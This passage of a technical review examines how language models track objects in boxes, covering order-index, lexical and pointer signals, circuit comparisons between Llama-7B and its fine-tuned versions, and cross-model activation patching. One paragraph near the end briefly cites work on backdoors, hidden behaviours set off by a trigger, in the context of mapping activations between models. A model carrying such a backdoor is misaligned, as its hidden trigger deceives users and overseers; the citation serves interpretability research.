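The experiments on the Llama models also involved only two people, two containers and two drinks. With two items, a mark that distinguishes "first" from "not first" is enough. Prakash and colleagues also tried stories with three of each. The larger Llama models could answer the questions that didn't involve seeing the other people, but the researchers ran the patching experiments on these stories only with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller model from another family, where they found the same method. Three is still far fewer than the seven boxes in the original task, and in longer lists an order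 index becomes a less reliable guide to the middle items.

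## Tests with longer lists and changing contents

Four of the boxes in a seven-box list are at an end or next to one, so longer lists better test how models retrieve the middle items. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on lists of 3 to 20 statements. It found that the models combine the order index with two other signals, which challenges the view that models find the answer by order alone.

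### One patch, three possible answers

Their experiment uses two prompts about what people love.

| Place in the list | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The researchers store the hidden state at the last token of the second prompt and patch it into the original prompt. The answer then depends on what the hidden state contains:

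- If it contains the order index, "second", the model should name the second item in the original list, "jam".
- If it contains the queried word, "Ann", the model should look up Ann in the original list and answer "ale".
- If it contains a direct pointer to the answer, the model should find "pie" in the original list and name it.

If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the three methods positional, lexical and reflexive.

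A direct pointer is useful when the answer comes before the queried word. Suppose the question is "Who loves pie?" and the list says Ann loves pie. The hidden state at "Ann" can't contain the later word "pie", so the model can't find "Ann" by searching for "pie". On the proposed account, the model copies a mark from "Ann" to "pie" as it reads the statement. The "pie" in the question picks up this mark and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Ann".

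In the example, "pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so a hidden state that already contained the word would produce the same result as a pointer. To distinguish these possibilities, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt's answer to a word that doesn't appear in the original prompt, such as "cod". When they patched gemma-2-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned Google model, at the last layer before it retrieves the answer, it did not output "cod", but it did when they patched one layer later. So at the earlier layer, the hidden state could lead the model to a word in the list but couldn't supply the word itself.

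### Lists of twenty statements

With 20 statements, gemma-2-2b-it's answer depended almost entirely on the order index when the index pointed to the start or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, the model gave the answer that the index predicted in only about 20% of cases. Picking a statement at random would give 5%, so the index still had an effect there, but the model can't have relied on it alone.

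Many of the other answers followed one of the two remaining signals. The model mainly used the direct pointer when the answer came first in its statement, mainly the queried word when the answer came last, and both when the answer came between two other items. Some answers matched none of the three predictions, but these clustered around the place that the index indicated. The index seems to point to a region that is narrow near the ends of the list and wide near the middle.

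Longer lists also contain more tokens, so the researchers added filler to the shorter ones until all had the same length. The results stayed close to those without filler, which suggests that the number of statements matters more than the number of tokens. The hidden states showed a similar pattern. A simple classifier could easily recognise the first and last statements from them, but it confused the middle ones more often as the list grew.

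When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 500 tokens of filler between statements, for a total of about 10,000, the queried word lost influence and the order index gained some. But the index also became less precise, and it almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except at the first statement.

### How much the other signals add

To measure the contribution of each signal, the researchers wrote an equation that predicts the model's answers after a patch. The score of the answer in statement i is

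Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex[l] · 1{i = l} + w_ref[r] · 1{i = r}

p, l and r are the places in the list indicated by the order index, the queried word and the direct pointer. N is a bell curve centred on p. Its width σ depends on p, so the curve can be wider when p is near the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of only one statement, because 1{i = l} is one when i equals l and zero otherwise. The weights w set the strength of each signal.

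They fitted the equation to data from gemma-2-2b-it, with 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. They then used Jensen-Shannon similarity to compare the equation's predicted probabilities with the model's on held-out combinations. This similarity is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap.

| Signals in the equation | Answer first in its statement | Answer second | Answer third |
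|---|---|---|---|
| Order index, exact place only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| None, all statements equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Order index with a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| The same, plus queried word | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| The same, plus direct pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the exact order index, which averages 0.44, and all three signals together, which average 0.95. This makes the index look worse than it is, because the exact version puts all the probability on one statement and so scores very low when the model names a neighbour. Spreading the index over a bell curve, without any other signal, raises the average to 0.76, so more than half of the gap comes from the index being imprecise and the rest from the other signals. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same task, the bell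 curve alone reaches about 0.83 and all three signals 0.93.

The patches also make the signals conflict, while in an ordinary prompt all three point to the same statement. When the researchers chose prompts in which the order index agreed with the stronger of the other two signals, gemma-2-2b-it consistently gave the answer they pointed to. The 20% figure thus measures how often the model follows the index when the signals conflict in the middle of the list, not how often it answers correctly there.

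### The Llama models

The nine models include the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Gur-Arieh and colleagues plot their results on two tasks, about objects in boxes and about musicians, and describe the same pattern as in the other models, where the index dominates at both ends of the list and the other two signals take over in the middle. They mention no difference between the 8B and 70B models, and the only effect of size they mention is in the Qwen family, where the index becomes more effective in larger models. They fitted the equation only to gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so there is no similarity score for Llama to compare with the 0.95.

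None of the nine models is Llama-7B, the model that Prakash and colleagues studied. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that the earlier work on lists of seven found retrieval by position, but that position alone predicted the models' behaviour poorly. That fits the best score of 0.38 in the follow-up tests on the position transmitters. Neither group works out whether the Llama-7B results conflict with the three-signal account. They probably don't, but this is an inference from the design of the two experiments.

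According to the three-signal account, a model can't look up the object by the queried word in the box task, because the object comes before its label. Consistent with this, adding the queried word to the equation for gemma-2-2b-it makes almost no difference when the answer comes first. The account therefore correctly predicts that no group of heads in Llama-7B responds mainly to the label test.

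The direct pointer is harder to rule out, because the alternate prompt in the position test contained none of the original objects. If the transmitters had carried a pointer to "vase", it would have had no visible effect, since "vase" wasn't in the original list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues deliberately created this situation in gemma-2-2b-it by choosing second prompts whose answer or queried word was missing from the original. The model then relied on the order index alone, and its answers scattered around the position the index indicated. The object test in Llama-7B would also miss a pointer, because a pointer to "rope" can't make the model say "rope" if the text doesn't contain that word.

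The position test shows that the transmitters carry an order index and that the model can use it. It doesn't show how much the model relies on the index in an ordinary prompt, where it could also follow a pointer. The edits along the order direction in Llama2-7B are better evidence on this point. They changed only two coordinates of the hidden state, so any pointer to the first object should have survived, yet the model named objects from the middle of the list. But the edits were large and may have given the index more influence than it normally has.

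A pointer could also explain the role of the structure readers. In gemma-2-2b-it, the pointer seems to travel from the answer to the queried word in the same statement, then to that word in the question, and finally to the last token. The chain of labels in Llama-7B follows the same route. In layers 8 to 12, Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the queried word in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after it, and accuracy fell to 6%. Heads that copy a pointer from "clock" to the first "R" would attend within the same statement and fail all three of the Llama-7B tests, as the structure readers did. Heads that write an order index at the label could have the same attention pattern, so this explanation is still a guess.

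Both questions could be tested in Llama-7B with alternate prompts that contain the original objects in a different order. A pointer would then have a target in the prompt and would give a different answer from the order index. Splitting the position scores by place in the list would also help, since the three-signal account predicts that the first and last boxes transfer best. The stories used with Llama-3-70B-Instruct had only two drinks, one at each end of the list, where the index should work almost perfectly.

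### Swapping the contents of two boxes

All these lists stay fixed once the model has read them, but Oh and Demberg used prompts that change the contents. They described three boxes holding, for example, a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T. They then gave an instruction to swap the items in Boxes R and S, and asked what Box R contains. The answer is "sock". They studied the instruction-tuned models Gemma2-9B, Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B.

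A model could store the new contents of each box as soon as it reads the swap instruction. Or it could leave the original list unchanged and apply the swap only when the question arrives. In the second case, the model would change Box R's order index from "first" to "second" and retrieve the second object.

Patching hidden states in Gemma2-9B supported the second method. The word "sock" went to the last token directly from its place in the original list, as "clock" does in Llama-7B. If the model had rewritten the boxes' contents after the swap, the object should have passed through the updated box instead. Oh and Demberg also replaced the hidden state at the full stop ending the swap instruction with one from a prompt with a different arrangement, then asked about each of the three boxes. If the full stop stored a complete new arrangement, this should have changed the answers for all the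 boxes, but the effect was only local. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger and more consistent effect, but this result is less informative because the model has read the question by then, and any method would have the answer or its location there. Results were similar with five boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap.

They then used path patching to trace a circuit, much as in the Llama-7B study but with five groups of heads, and tested it by mean-ablating all the heads outside it.

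| Model | Heads in the circuit | Full model | Circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

These accuracies come from an easier test than the one for Llama-7B. An answer counts as correct if the right object scores higher than the other candidates, even if the model would have output something else. This explains why random heads score about a third here and zero in Llama-7B.

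One group of heads at the last token, which Oh and Demberg call dereferencers, seems to determine where the model attends. To find out how, they changed binding IDs using differences between averages, as Feng and Steinhardt had, but in the heads' queries, keys or both instead of in the hidden states. The table gives the resulting change in the log ratio of attention to the new place over attention to the old one, and the change in the new object's score relative to the old object's.

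| What they edited | Gemma2-9B: attention | Gemma2-9B: score | Llama3.1-8B: attention | Llama3.1-8B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Queries | 2.66 | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 | 1.20 | 2.92 |
| Keys of boxes only | 1.92 | 0.04 | 1.59 | −0.02 |
| Keys of objects only | 2.25 | 4.35 | 0.78 | 2.70 |
| Queries and keys together | −0.12 | 1.57 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

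In Gemma2-9B, editing the queries multiplied the attention ratio by about 14 (e^2.66). Editing the keys had a similar effect. When the researchers edited both, the query for the new ID matched the edited keys at the old position, and attention stayed there. This is the expected result if the heads compare an ID in the query with an ID in the key.

In Llama3.1-8B, by contrast, editing the queries had no more effect than a random-direction edit, while editing the keys shifted both attention and the answer. Editing both together did not cancel the shift in attention. Llama3.2-3B showed the same pattern, including on the prompts it answered correctly, so its lower accuracy isn't the reason. However, the difference between the families is less consistent than these two columns suggest. In Gemma3-12B, the shifts were only 0.26 from editing queries and 0.29 from editing keys, about a tenth of those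 in Gemma2-9B.

A key can direct attention only if it matches the query, so the Llama queries must contain something that helps select the right place. This may be an ID that doesn't lie along a straight direction, which Oh and Demberg acknowledge their method could miss. It may also be the box label. In their statements, such as "Box R contains the rabbit", the label comes before the object, so the hidden state at the object can contain the label, and the model could use the queried label to find the object. Averaging over prompts with random labels would remove the labels from the estimated direction, so editing that direction wouldn't affect this lookup.

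The study's results are consistent with retrieval by order index, since the IDs follow the boxes' order in the initial list and the edits move attention. But its statements are all the same length, so it adds little evidence that the index is separate from token position.

### Adding and removing objects

In a 2026 ICML paper, Tang and colleagues used up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects, as in Kim and Schuster's original box task. The object comes before the label, as in the Llama-7B prompts.

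On these prompts, with one operation on the queried box, Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly the right set of objects only 28.8% of the time, and CodeLlama-13B only 5.1%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised these rates to 91.3% and 16.1%, respectively. The study mostly used prompts without examples and, for tracing circuits, cases where the model's first predicted object was correct. On prompts that add an object, CodeLlama-13B got the first object right 91% of the time but the full set only 19% of the time. The circuits therefore show how the model finds one correct object but show less about how it produces the full set.

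To test whether the models keep a running record of all the boxes, Tang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden state at the last token. For the objects mentioned in the prompt, classifiers that had to identify which box an object was in were right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 12% for guessing. Classifiers that only had to identify whether an object was in the queried box reached almost 90%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The 90% figure is somewhat misleading because most objects are not in the queried box. When these classifiers predicted that an object was in the box, they were right only 57% of the time, and they missed 37% of the objects that were there. Results were far worse at the label in the question, two tokens earlier, so the model seems to combine the information only at the last token.

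The researchers also found no sequence of updates across layers. If the model applied the operations one after another at the last token, classifiers should have found the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. Instead, they found both in about the same layers. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results. A linear classifier can miss information that is present, but Oh and Demberg, using a different method, also concluded that the models leave the text's statements as they are and combine them when they have to answer.

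The order index also matters here, at least when an operation adds an object. The patches at CodeLlama-13B's last token, described earlier, transferred the places of both the listed and the added object, and directions selected for one worked equally well for the other. The patches worked better for the added object, which comes late in the prompt, where the index should be strong according to the three-signal account. The circuits for listed and added objects also share a fair number of value fetchers and position transmitters, but few position detectors.

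Another experiment shows that the index is imprecise. Tang and colleagues used their classifiers to erase the information at an added object's token that marks the object as present. The model then often stopped naming the box's original object as well, and in about 80% of these errors it named an object next to a correct one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same scatter around the correct position, but they had not tested this Llama model.

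Removal works differently. Sentences such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" mark the removed object, making the model less likely to name it. When the researchers erased this mark at the object's token in the early layers of CodeLlama-13B, the model named the removed object again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box label had no effect, even though their classifiers could detect it there. The mark seems to mean "not the jar", regardless of the box. To test for an order index, they patched in the removal sentence from a prompt where the removed object had a different place in the list. If the sentence carried that place, the model should have dropped whichever object held it in the original list. It did so in about 15% of cases at best, so the index plays at most a minor part in removal.

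The ordinary prompts don't reveal this shortcut, because each object is in only one box, so removing it everywhere gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of prompt in which the shortcut should fail, with 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
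| Two boxes contain the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is ambiguous. If the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0, a reader might assume the box number is a mistake and take the hat out of Box 3. The other two situations have clear answers. The 70B model handles the last one almost perfectly, so it can't be permanently ruling out the object's name.

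Erasing the removal mark brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, but in only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's failures in the third. Tang and colleagues suggest that the third situation also requires the model to work out which operation came last, and that erasing the mark does not help with this.

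## Running the base model's circuit in its fine-tuned versions

Arithmetic training raises accuracy on the box task, but Prakash and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still use the base model's circuit. The experiments largely support the claim that the same heads perform the task, and also that the heads whose role is known keep that role. In the arithmetic models, though, these heads produce more correct answers than they do in the base model.

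Comparing the models head by head makes sense only because all four started from the same weights. Two models trained separately could have equivalent heads in different places.

### Llama's 72 heads in the other models

In each fine-tuned model, Prakash and colleagues kept exactly the 72 heads found in Llama-7B, at the same tokens, and mean-ablated all the others. The kept heads use the fine-tuned model's own weights, so the test can show that the model still retrieves the attribute with the same heads at the same tokens, but not that fine-tuning left those heads unchanged.

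| Model | Full model | Llama's 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0.01 or less in every model. Vicuna-7B's loss of 0.02 is within sampling error, so there is no sign that it needs any heads that Llama-7B doesn't.

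The scores of 0.89 and 0.88 are less impressive than they look. If arithmetic training had improved only heads outside the circuit, the circuit's 72 heads would still score 0.66, and faithfulness in Goat-7B would be 0.66/0.82, or 0.80. If it had improved only those 72 heads, faithfulness would be 1.00. The actual scores are roughly halfway between 0.80 and 1.00.

The circuit's accuracy rises by 0.07 in Goat-7B and 0.06 in FLoat-7B, while the full models' accuracy rises by 0.16. Each of the circuit's gains is a little over twice its standard error, so they are probably real, but the circuit's exact share of the full gain is uncertain. Some of the circuit's gain may also come from the perceptrons, which the test leaves running and which FLoat-7B's training could change.

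FLoat-7B's scores are almost the same as Goat-7B's, so the limits that LoRA puts on training don't explain why the base circuit survives.

### Whether the groups keep their roles

A head can remain important after fine-tuning but change its function, so Prakash and colleagues patched the heads their masks had selected in Llama-7B in each fine-tuned model, using the object, label and position tests. The value fetchers again responded mainly to the object test, and the other two groups to the position test. Position scores in Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B were similar to Llama-7B's, and those in FLoat-7B were higher. Object scores were higher in all three fine-tuned models, by as much as 20% in Goat-7B.

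The higher object scores don't show that the value fetchers improved. The patched heads can supply the alternate prompt's answer only if the alternate run found it. Goat-7B finds the right object about 24% more often than Llama-7B (0.82 against 0.66), so its object score could rise by about 20% even if only the earlier steps had improved. Better earlier steps can't be the whole explanation, because the object score also rose in Vicuna-7B, which is no better than Llama-7B at the box task.

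The researchers also searched for circuits in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B separately and trained new masks on them. The table shows how many heads in each group the masks selected.

| Group and test | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value fetchers, object | 40 of 40 | 56 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| Position transmitters, position | 5 of 7 | 15 of 28 | 13 of 29 |
| Position detectors, position | 14 of 20 | 18 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
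| Structure readers | none of 5 | none of 39 | none of 38 |

Each group of heads responds to the same test in all three models. Prakash and colleagues also say that the additional heads implement exactly the same functionality, but the masks don't establish this. The masks leave out 86 of the 175 heads in Goat-7B's circuit and 80 heads in FLoat-7B's, so nearly half of each circuit has no demonstrated role. In Llama-7B, they leave out 13 of the 72 heads.

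### The circuits found in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B

The separate searches in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B used path patching and pruning, as in Llama-7B. Both found four groups of heads at the same tokens, in similar layers, with the same kinds of links. When each circuit is run alone in its own model, faithfulness is 0.99 for Goat-7B and 1.00 for FLoat-7B.

| Group | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | Shared with Llama-7B | FLoat-7B | Shared with Llama-7B |
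|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, value fetchers | 40 | 68 | 27 | 68 | 27 |
| B, position transmitters | 7 | 28 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| C, position detectors | 20 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 15 |
| D, structure readers | 5 | 39 | 5 | 38 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 | 175 | 54 |

This overlap is far above chance. On average, 68 heads drawn at random from 1,024 would include fewer than three of Llama-7B's 40 value fetchers.

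Prakash and colleagues call Goat-7B's circuit "approximately a superset" of Llama-7B's, and say that FLoat-7B's "indeed forms a superset". A superset would contain all 72 heads in Llama-7B's circuit, but each fine-tuned model's circuit lacks 18 of them. The description is fair for the transmitters and structure readers, since Goat-7B's circuit lacks only one of those 12 heads and FLoat-7B's lacks none. It doesn't fit the value fetchers, a third of which are missing. FLoat-7B's circuit even lacks head 3 in layer 21 (L21H3), which represents the value fetchers in the paper's diagram of the Llama-7B circuit.

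The counts by group slightly understate the overlap. Five of the 13 value fetchers missing from Goat-7B's Group A appear in its Group B, which acts at the same token. The change of group doesn't affect an ablation test, because the head stays on at the last token either way. Counted by head and token, Goat-7B's circuit contains 59 of Llama-7B's 72 heads and FLoat-7B's contains 55.

These five heads may have changed roles. But no head is in both A and B in any of the three circuits, so the searches may also have divided similar heads differently. L15H13, a value fetcher in Llama-7B and a transmitter in both arithmetic models, is the most likely to have changed roles. If it did, its attention at the last token should have moved from the correct object to the label in the question, which would be easy to check.

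The other missing heads show little pattern. Only four of Llama-7B's value fetchers are absent from the last token in both arithmetic circuits. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B share only 113 of their 175 heads, although both were trained on the same arithmetic data. Their circuits still work in each other's models, with a faithfulness of 0.96 for Goat-7B's heads in FLoat-7B and 0.93 for FLoat-7B's heads in Goat-7B.

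Circuits can differ this much without any change to the model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for the circuit behind a simple copying task, using words from several frequency bands and repeating each search three times with fresh samples. The circuits differed between bands, and even between repeats within a band. But connections found only with rare words, for example, also helped with common ones, and the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The same tests detected a difference between small transformers trained to follow two different rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a structural difference between circuits is not enough to show that their mechanisms differ.

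They varied the input to one model at a time, whereas the box study compares different models, so we can't tell from their result how much of the difference here is noise. We could find out by repeating the Llama-7B search with new prompts. If a second search recovered only about 54 of the 72 heads, we wouldn't need fine-tuning to explain why 18 are missing from Goat-7B.

### Whether fine-tuning added heads

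The growth from 72 to 175 heads doesn't establish that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit, although Prakash and colleagues infer this from it. They chose to start the search with 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in each arithmetic model, and pruning could only reduce these numbers, so Llama-7B's circuit could not have reached 175 heads however the model works.

The structure readers are the clearest case. The search started with five heads in Llama-7B and kept all five, while in Goat-7B it started with 40 and kept 39. The group is nearly eight times as large in Goat-7B because the search started with eight times as many heads. Pruning removed none of the five in Llama-7B, so a sixth or a tenth head might also have passed the test.

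The paper doesn't explain the different starting points. The researchers may have stopped adding heads once the circuit matched the full model, which would have happened sooner in Llama-7B because it had a lower accuracy to match. In the Pythia study, raising or lowering the cut-off for including a connection by one step changed the circuit's size by a factor of two or three, but how well it transferred by at most 5.5 percentage points. Goat-7B's circuit is 2.4 times as large as Llama-7B's, which is within that range.

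Later work suggests better comparisons. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) keeps the top-scoring 5% of connections both before and after fine-tuning. This shows which connections fine-tuning moves into or out of that group, but not whether the circuit has grown.

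*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) calls heads emergent if they appear in a model's circuit only after further training, then sets five to ten of them to zero to see whether the model gets worse at reasoning tasks. Prakash and colleagues report no such test for the heads found only in Goat-7B or FLoat-7B. The test would show only that Goat-7B uses its heads, and showing that fine-tuning added them would also require removing the same heads from Llama-7B and finding no effect.

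Two details suggest a real change. One is that the fine-tuned models' circuits have more value fetchers in the last four layers. Goat-7B's has 14 there and FLoat-7B's has nine, while Llama-7B's has one. L30H4 is ninth in Goat-7B's list of value fetchers and seventh in FLoat-7B's, but absent from Llama-7B's. The paper doesn't state whether the lists run from the strongest head to the weakest. If they do, a longer search can't easily explain the difference, because the Llama-7B search started with 50 value fetchers. However, pruning removed ten of those, and L30H4 may have been among them.

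The models also differ in how well they perform without their value fetcher heads. Llama-7B falls from 0.66 to 0.19 when its 40 are removed. Goat-7B still scores 0.41 without its 68, and FLoat-7B still scores 0.51 without its own. The arithmetic models must have more ways to retrieve the object that don't depend on the listed heads. Fine-tuning may have created these, or strengthened heads that already contributed a little to retrieval in Llama-7B. Removing Goat-7B's 68 heads from Llama-7B would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

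### Goat-7B's heads in the unmodified Llama-7B

Prakash and colleagues ran the arithmetic models' circuits in the base model. The table gives the accuracy of each set of heads in each model, with all other heads mean-ablated.

| Heads kept | Llama-7B | Vicuna-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B's 72 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Goat-7B's 175 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
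| FLoat-7B's 175 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| All | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Llama-7B scores 0.77 when only the heads found in Goat-7B are running, 0.11 more than when all its heads are running. The difference is nearly four times its standard error, and Vicuna-7B shows almost the same gain. The researchers searched for these heads in Goat-7B, so they can't have produced this result by choosing heads that happened to suit Llama-7B.

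Goat-7B's list of heads works better in Llama-7B than Llama-7B's own list, even though Llama-7B was never fine-tuned on arithmetic. This is the best evidence against the idea that fine-tuning built a new circuit, because many of the heads that appear only in Goat-7B's circuit must already have been useful in Llama-7B. A search that began with 200 heads in Llama-7B would probably have found many of them.

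If 175 heads do better alone than with the rest of the model, something in the rest lowers accuracy. Prakash and colleagues suspect negative heads, which make the model less likely to choose the correct object. *Interpretability in the Wild* had found such heads in GPT-2 small. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) also explains circuits that outperform their models by saying that a model contains some heads that help and others that hurt. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit that processes misleading sentences, but it measures differences between scores, which have no upper limit. In the box task, faithfulness in Llama-7B can't exceed 1/0.66, or about 1.5, because accuracy can't exceed 1 and the full model's is 0.66.

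Nobody has identified the interfering heads in Llama-7B, and some of them may not be negative in the strict sense. A head that attends to the wrong objects at random would also lower accuracy, and mean ablation would remove that noise. The same head could also help at one token and interfere at another, since the test keeps heads only at the last token and the two labels. The averages themselves may help instead, because if some of Llama-7B's mistakes are words that aren't in the list, replacing thousands of outputs with their average over box prompts might push the model towards naming an object. Restoring the ablated heads a few at a time would show which ones lower accuracy, and the wrong answers would show whether those heads favour another object in the list.

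The perfect faithfulness of Llama-7B's own circuit is therefore probably a coincidence, with the loss from omitting some helpful heads canceling the gain from omitting interfering ones.

Mueller and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" mixes up two aims, and they propose a separate measure for each. The first measures how well a circuit performs, so 1.17, the faithfulness of Goat-7B's heads in Llama-7B, is better than 1.00. The second measures how far a circuit is from the full model in either direction, so 1.17 is as bad as 0.83. Goat-7B's heads are the best account of how Llama-7B gets answers right by the first measure, but a poor account of its normal behavior, including its mistakes, by the second. Prakash and colleagues kept only heads that help, so their lists suit the first aim better.

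Another possible reading of the table is that arithmetic training helped Goat-7B largely by strengthening the useful heads or weakening the ones that interfere with them. Goat-7B scores 0.81 with only the 175 heads in its circuit and 0.82 with all its heads, so the others make almost no difference. In Llama-7B, those other heads lower the score by 0.11. When both models run with only the 175 heads, the gap between them shrinks from 0.16 to 0.04, which is within sampling error.

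FLoat-7B doesn't fit this reading as well. With only FLoat-7B's 175 heads running, Llama-7B scores 0.69 and FLoat-7B 0.82, so most of the gap remains. FLoat-7B's list may leave out heads that Llama-7B relies on, or training all the weights may have improved the listed heads more than LoRA did. Running only the 113 heads common to both lists in all the models would give a fairer comparison. Fine-tuning also may not weaken interfering heads in general. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), which studies how models complete a sentence with the right name, reports that fine-tuning amplified the negative heads too.

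If a model already has the heads it needs, training only those heads should be enough to improve it. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried this with mathematical word problems in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*. They found the point where a wrong solution diverged from a correct one, then doubled the outputs of attention heads and perceptron neurons to see which ones favoured the correct next token. Updating only those raised accuracy by up to 11.4%, in some cases by changing as little as 1.59% of the model's components, and had little effect on general tests of knowledge. The updates could change what a component computes as well as how strongly it acts, so amplification alone may not explain the gain.

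## Patching heads from fine-tuned models into the base model

The ablation experiments suggest that Llama-7B already has many of the heads that Goat-7B uses, but they don't show which step of the lookup improved with arithmetic training. To find that step, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies activations from one model into the same components of another model running on the same prompt. Ordinary activation patching copies activations between runs of a single model on different prompts. Because cross-model patching keeps the prompt the same, any difference between the activations comes from the models' weights.

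### One prompt in two models

Suppose Llama-7B answers the question about Box R with "coat", while Goat-7B correctly answers "clock". Testing the position transmitters on this prompt takes three steps:

1. Run Goat-7B on the prompt and store the outputs of its transmitters at the last token.
2. Run Llama-7B on the same prompt. At the heads with the same layer and number, replace Llama's outputs at the last token with the stored ones.
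3. Let Llama-7B compute everything else with its own weights, and note its answer.

If the answer changes to "clock", Goat-7B's transmitters supplied something that Llama-7B's own did not. The patched model's accuracy over many prompts shows how much of the gap between 0.66 and 0.82 these outputs can close.

Prakash and colleagues patched one group of heads at a time, from Goat-7B and then from FLoat-7B. They chose the heads from each fine-tuned model's own circuit, so some of the replaced outputs belong to heads outside Llama-7B's 72-head circuit. In each group they patched only the heads that the masks had selected, except that they patched all of the structure readers, because no test had shown what these heads do.

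### Why Llama-7B can read the copied vectors

A head's output is useful only if the weights that receive it have learned to use it. If two models represented "third" along different directions, a vector copied from one to the other would act like noise. They could also use the same direction but a different scale. If Goat-7B spaced its order indices twice as far apart as Llama-7B does, its "third" might fall where Llama-7B represents "fifth".

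Such mismatches are unlikely because Goat-7B and FLoat-7B both started as exact copies of Llama-7B, so at first the later heads could use every earlier head's output. If training had moved a head's output to a new direction, later heads could not have used it unless they changed too, and arithmetic training doesn't obviously favor changing both together. LoRA restricts the changes further in Goat-7B. Prakash and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned models could still have used entirely different directions or magnitudes. But patching raised Llama-7B's accuracy, which is evidence that they don't, because vectors that Llama-7B couldn't use should have lowered it.

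Researchers who patch between unrelated models usually need to map one model's activations to the other's first. In a forum post on backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues learn this mapping with both an autoencoder, a small neural network, and an affine transformation, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. Even a good mapping may not be enough. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tried to pass an intermediate reasoning state from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. They report that the attempt failed, although their linear layer learnt a strong map between the two models' normalised states.

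A patch may have no effect because the donor's heads are no better than the receiver's, or because they are better but incompatible with the rest of the receiver model.

### Results for the four groups

The results were similar whether the outputs came from Goat-7B or FLoat-7B.

| Group patched | Effect on Llama-7B's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Value fetchers | rises to the fine-tuned model's level, 0.82 |
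| Position transmitters | rises substantially above 0.66 |
| Position detectors | no gain reported |
| Structure readers | no gain reported |

Prakash and colleagues report the accuracies only in a chart and in words, so the transmitters' exact share of the gain is hard to state. It is smaller than the value fetchers' share, which they describe as the largest.

They conclude that the fine-tuned models' value fetchers write an enhanced representation of the correct object, and that the transmitters pass on "augmented positional information". They attribute the gain mainly to an improved ability to handle this information. They suspect that this comes from both the additional heads in the fine-tuned circuits and improvements in the heads that all the models share.

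### The value fetchers' outputs contain the answer

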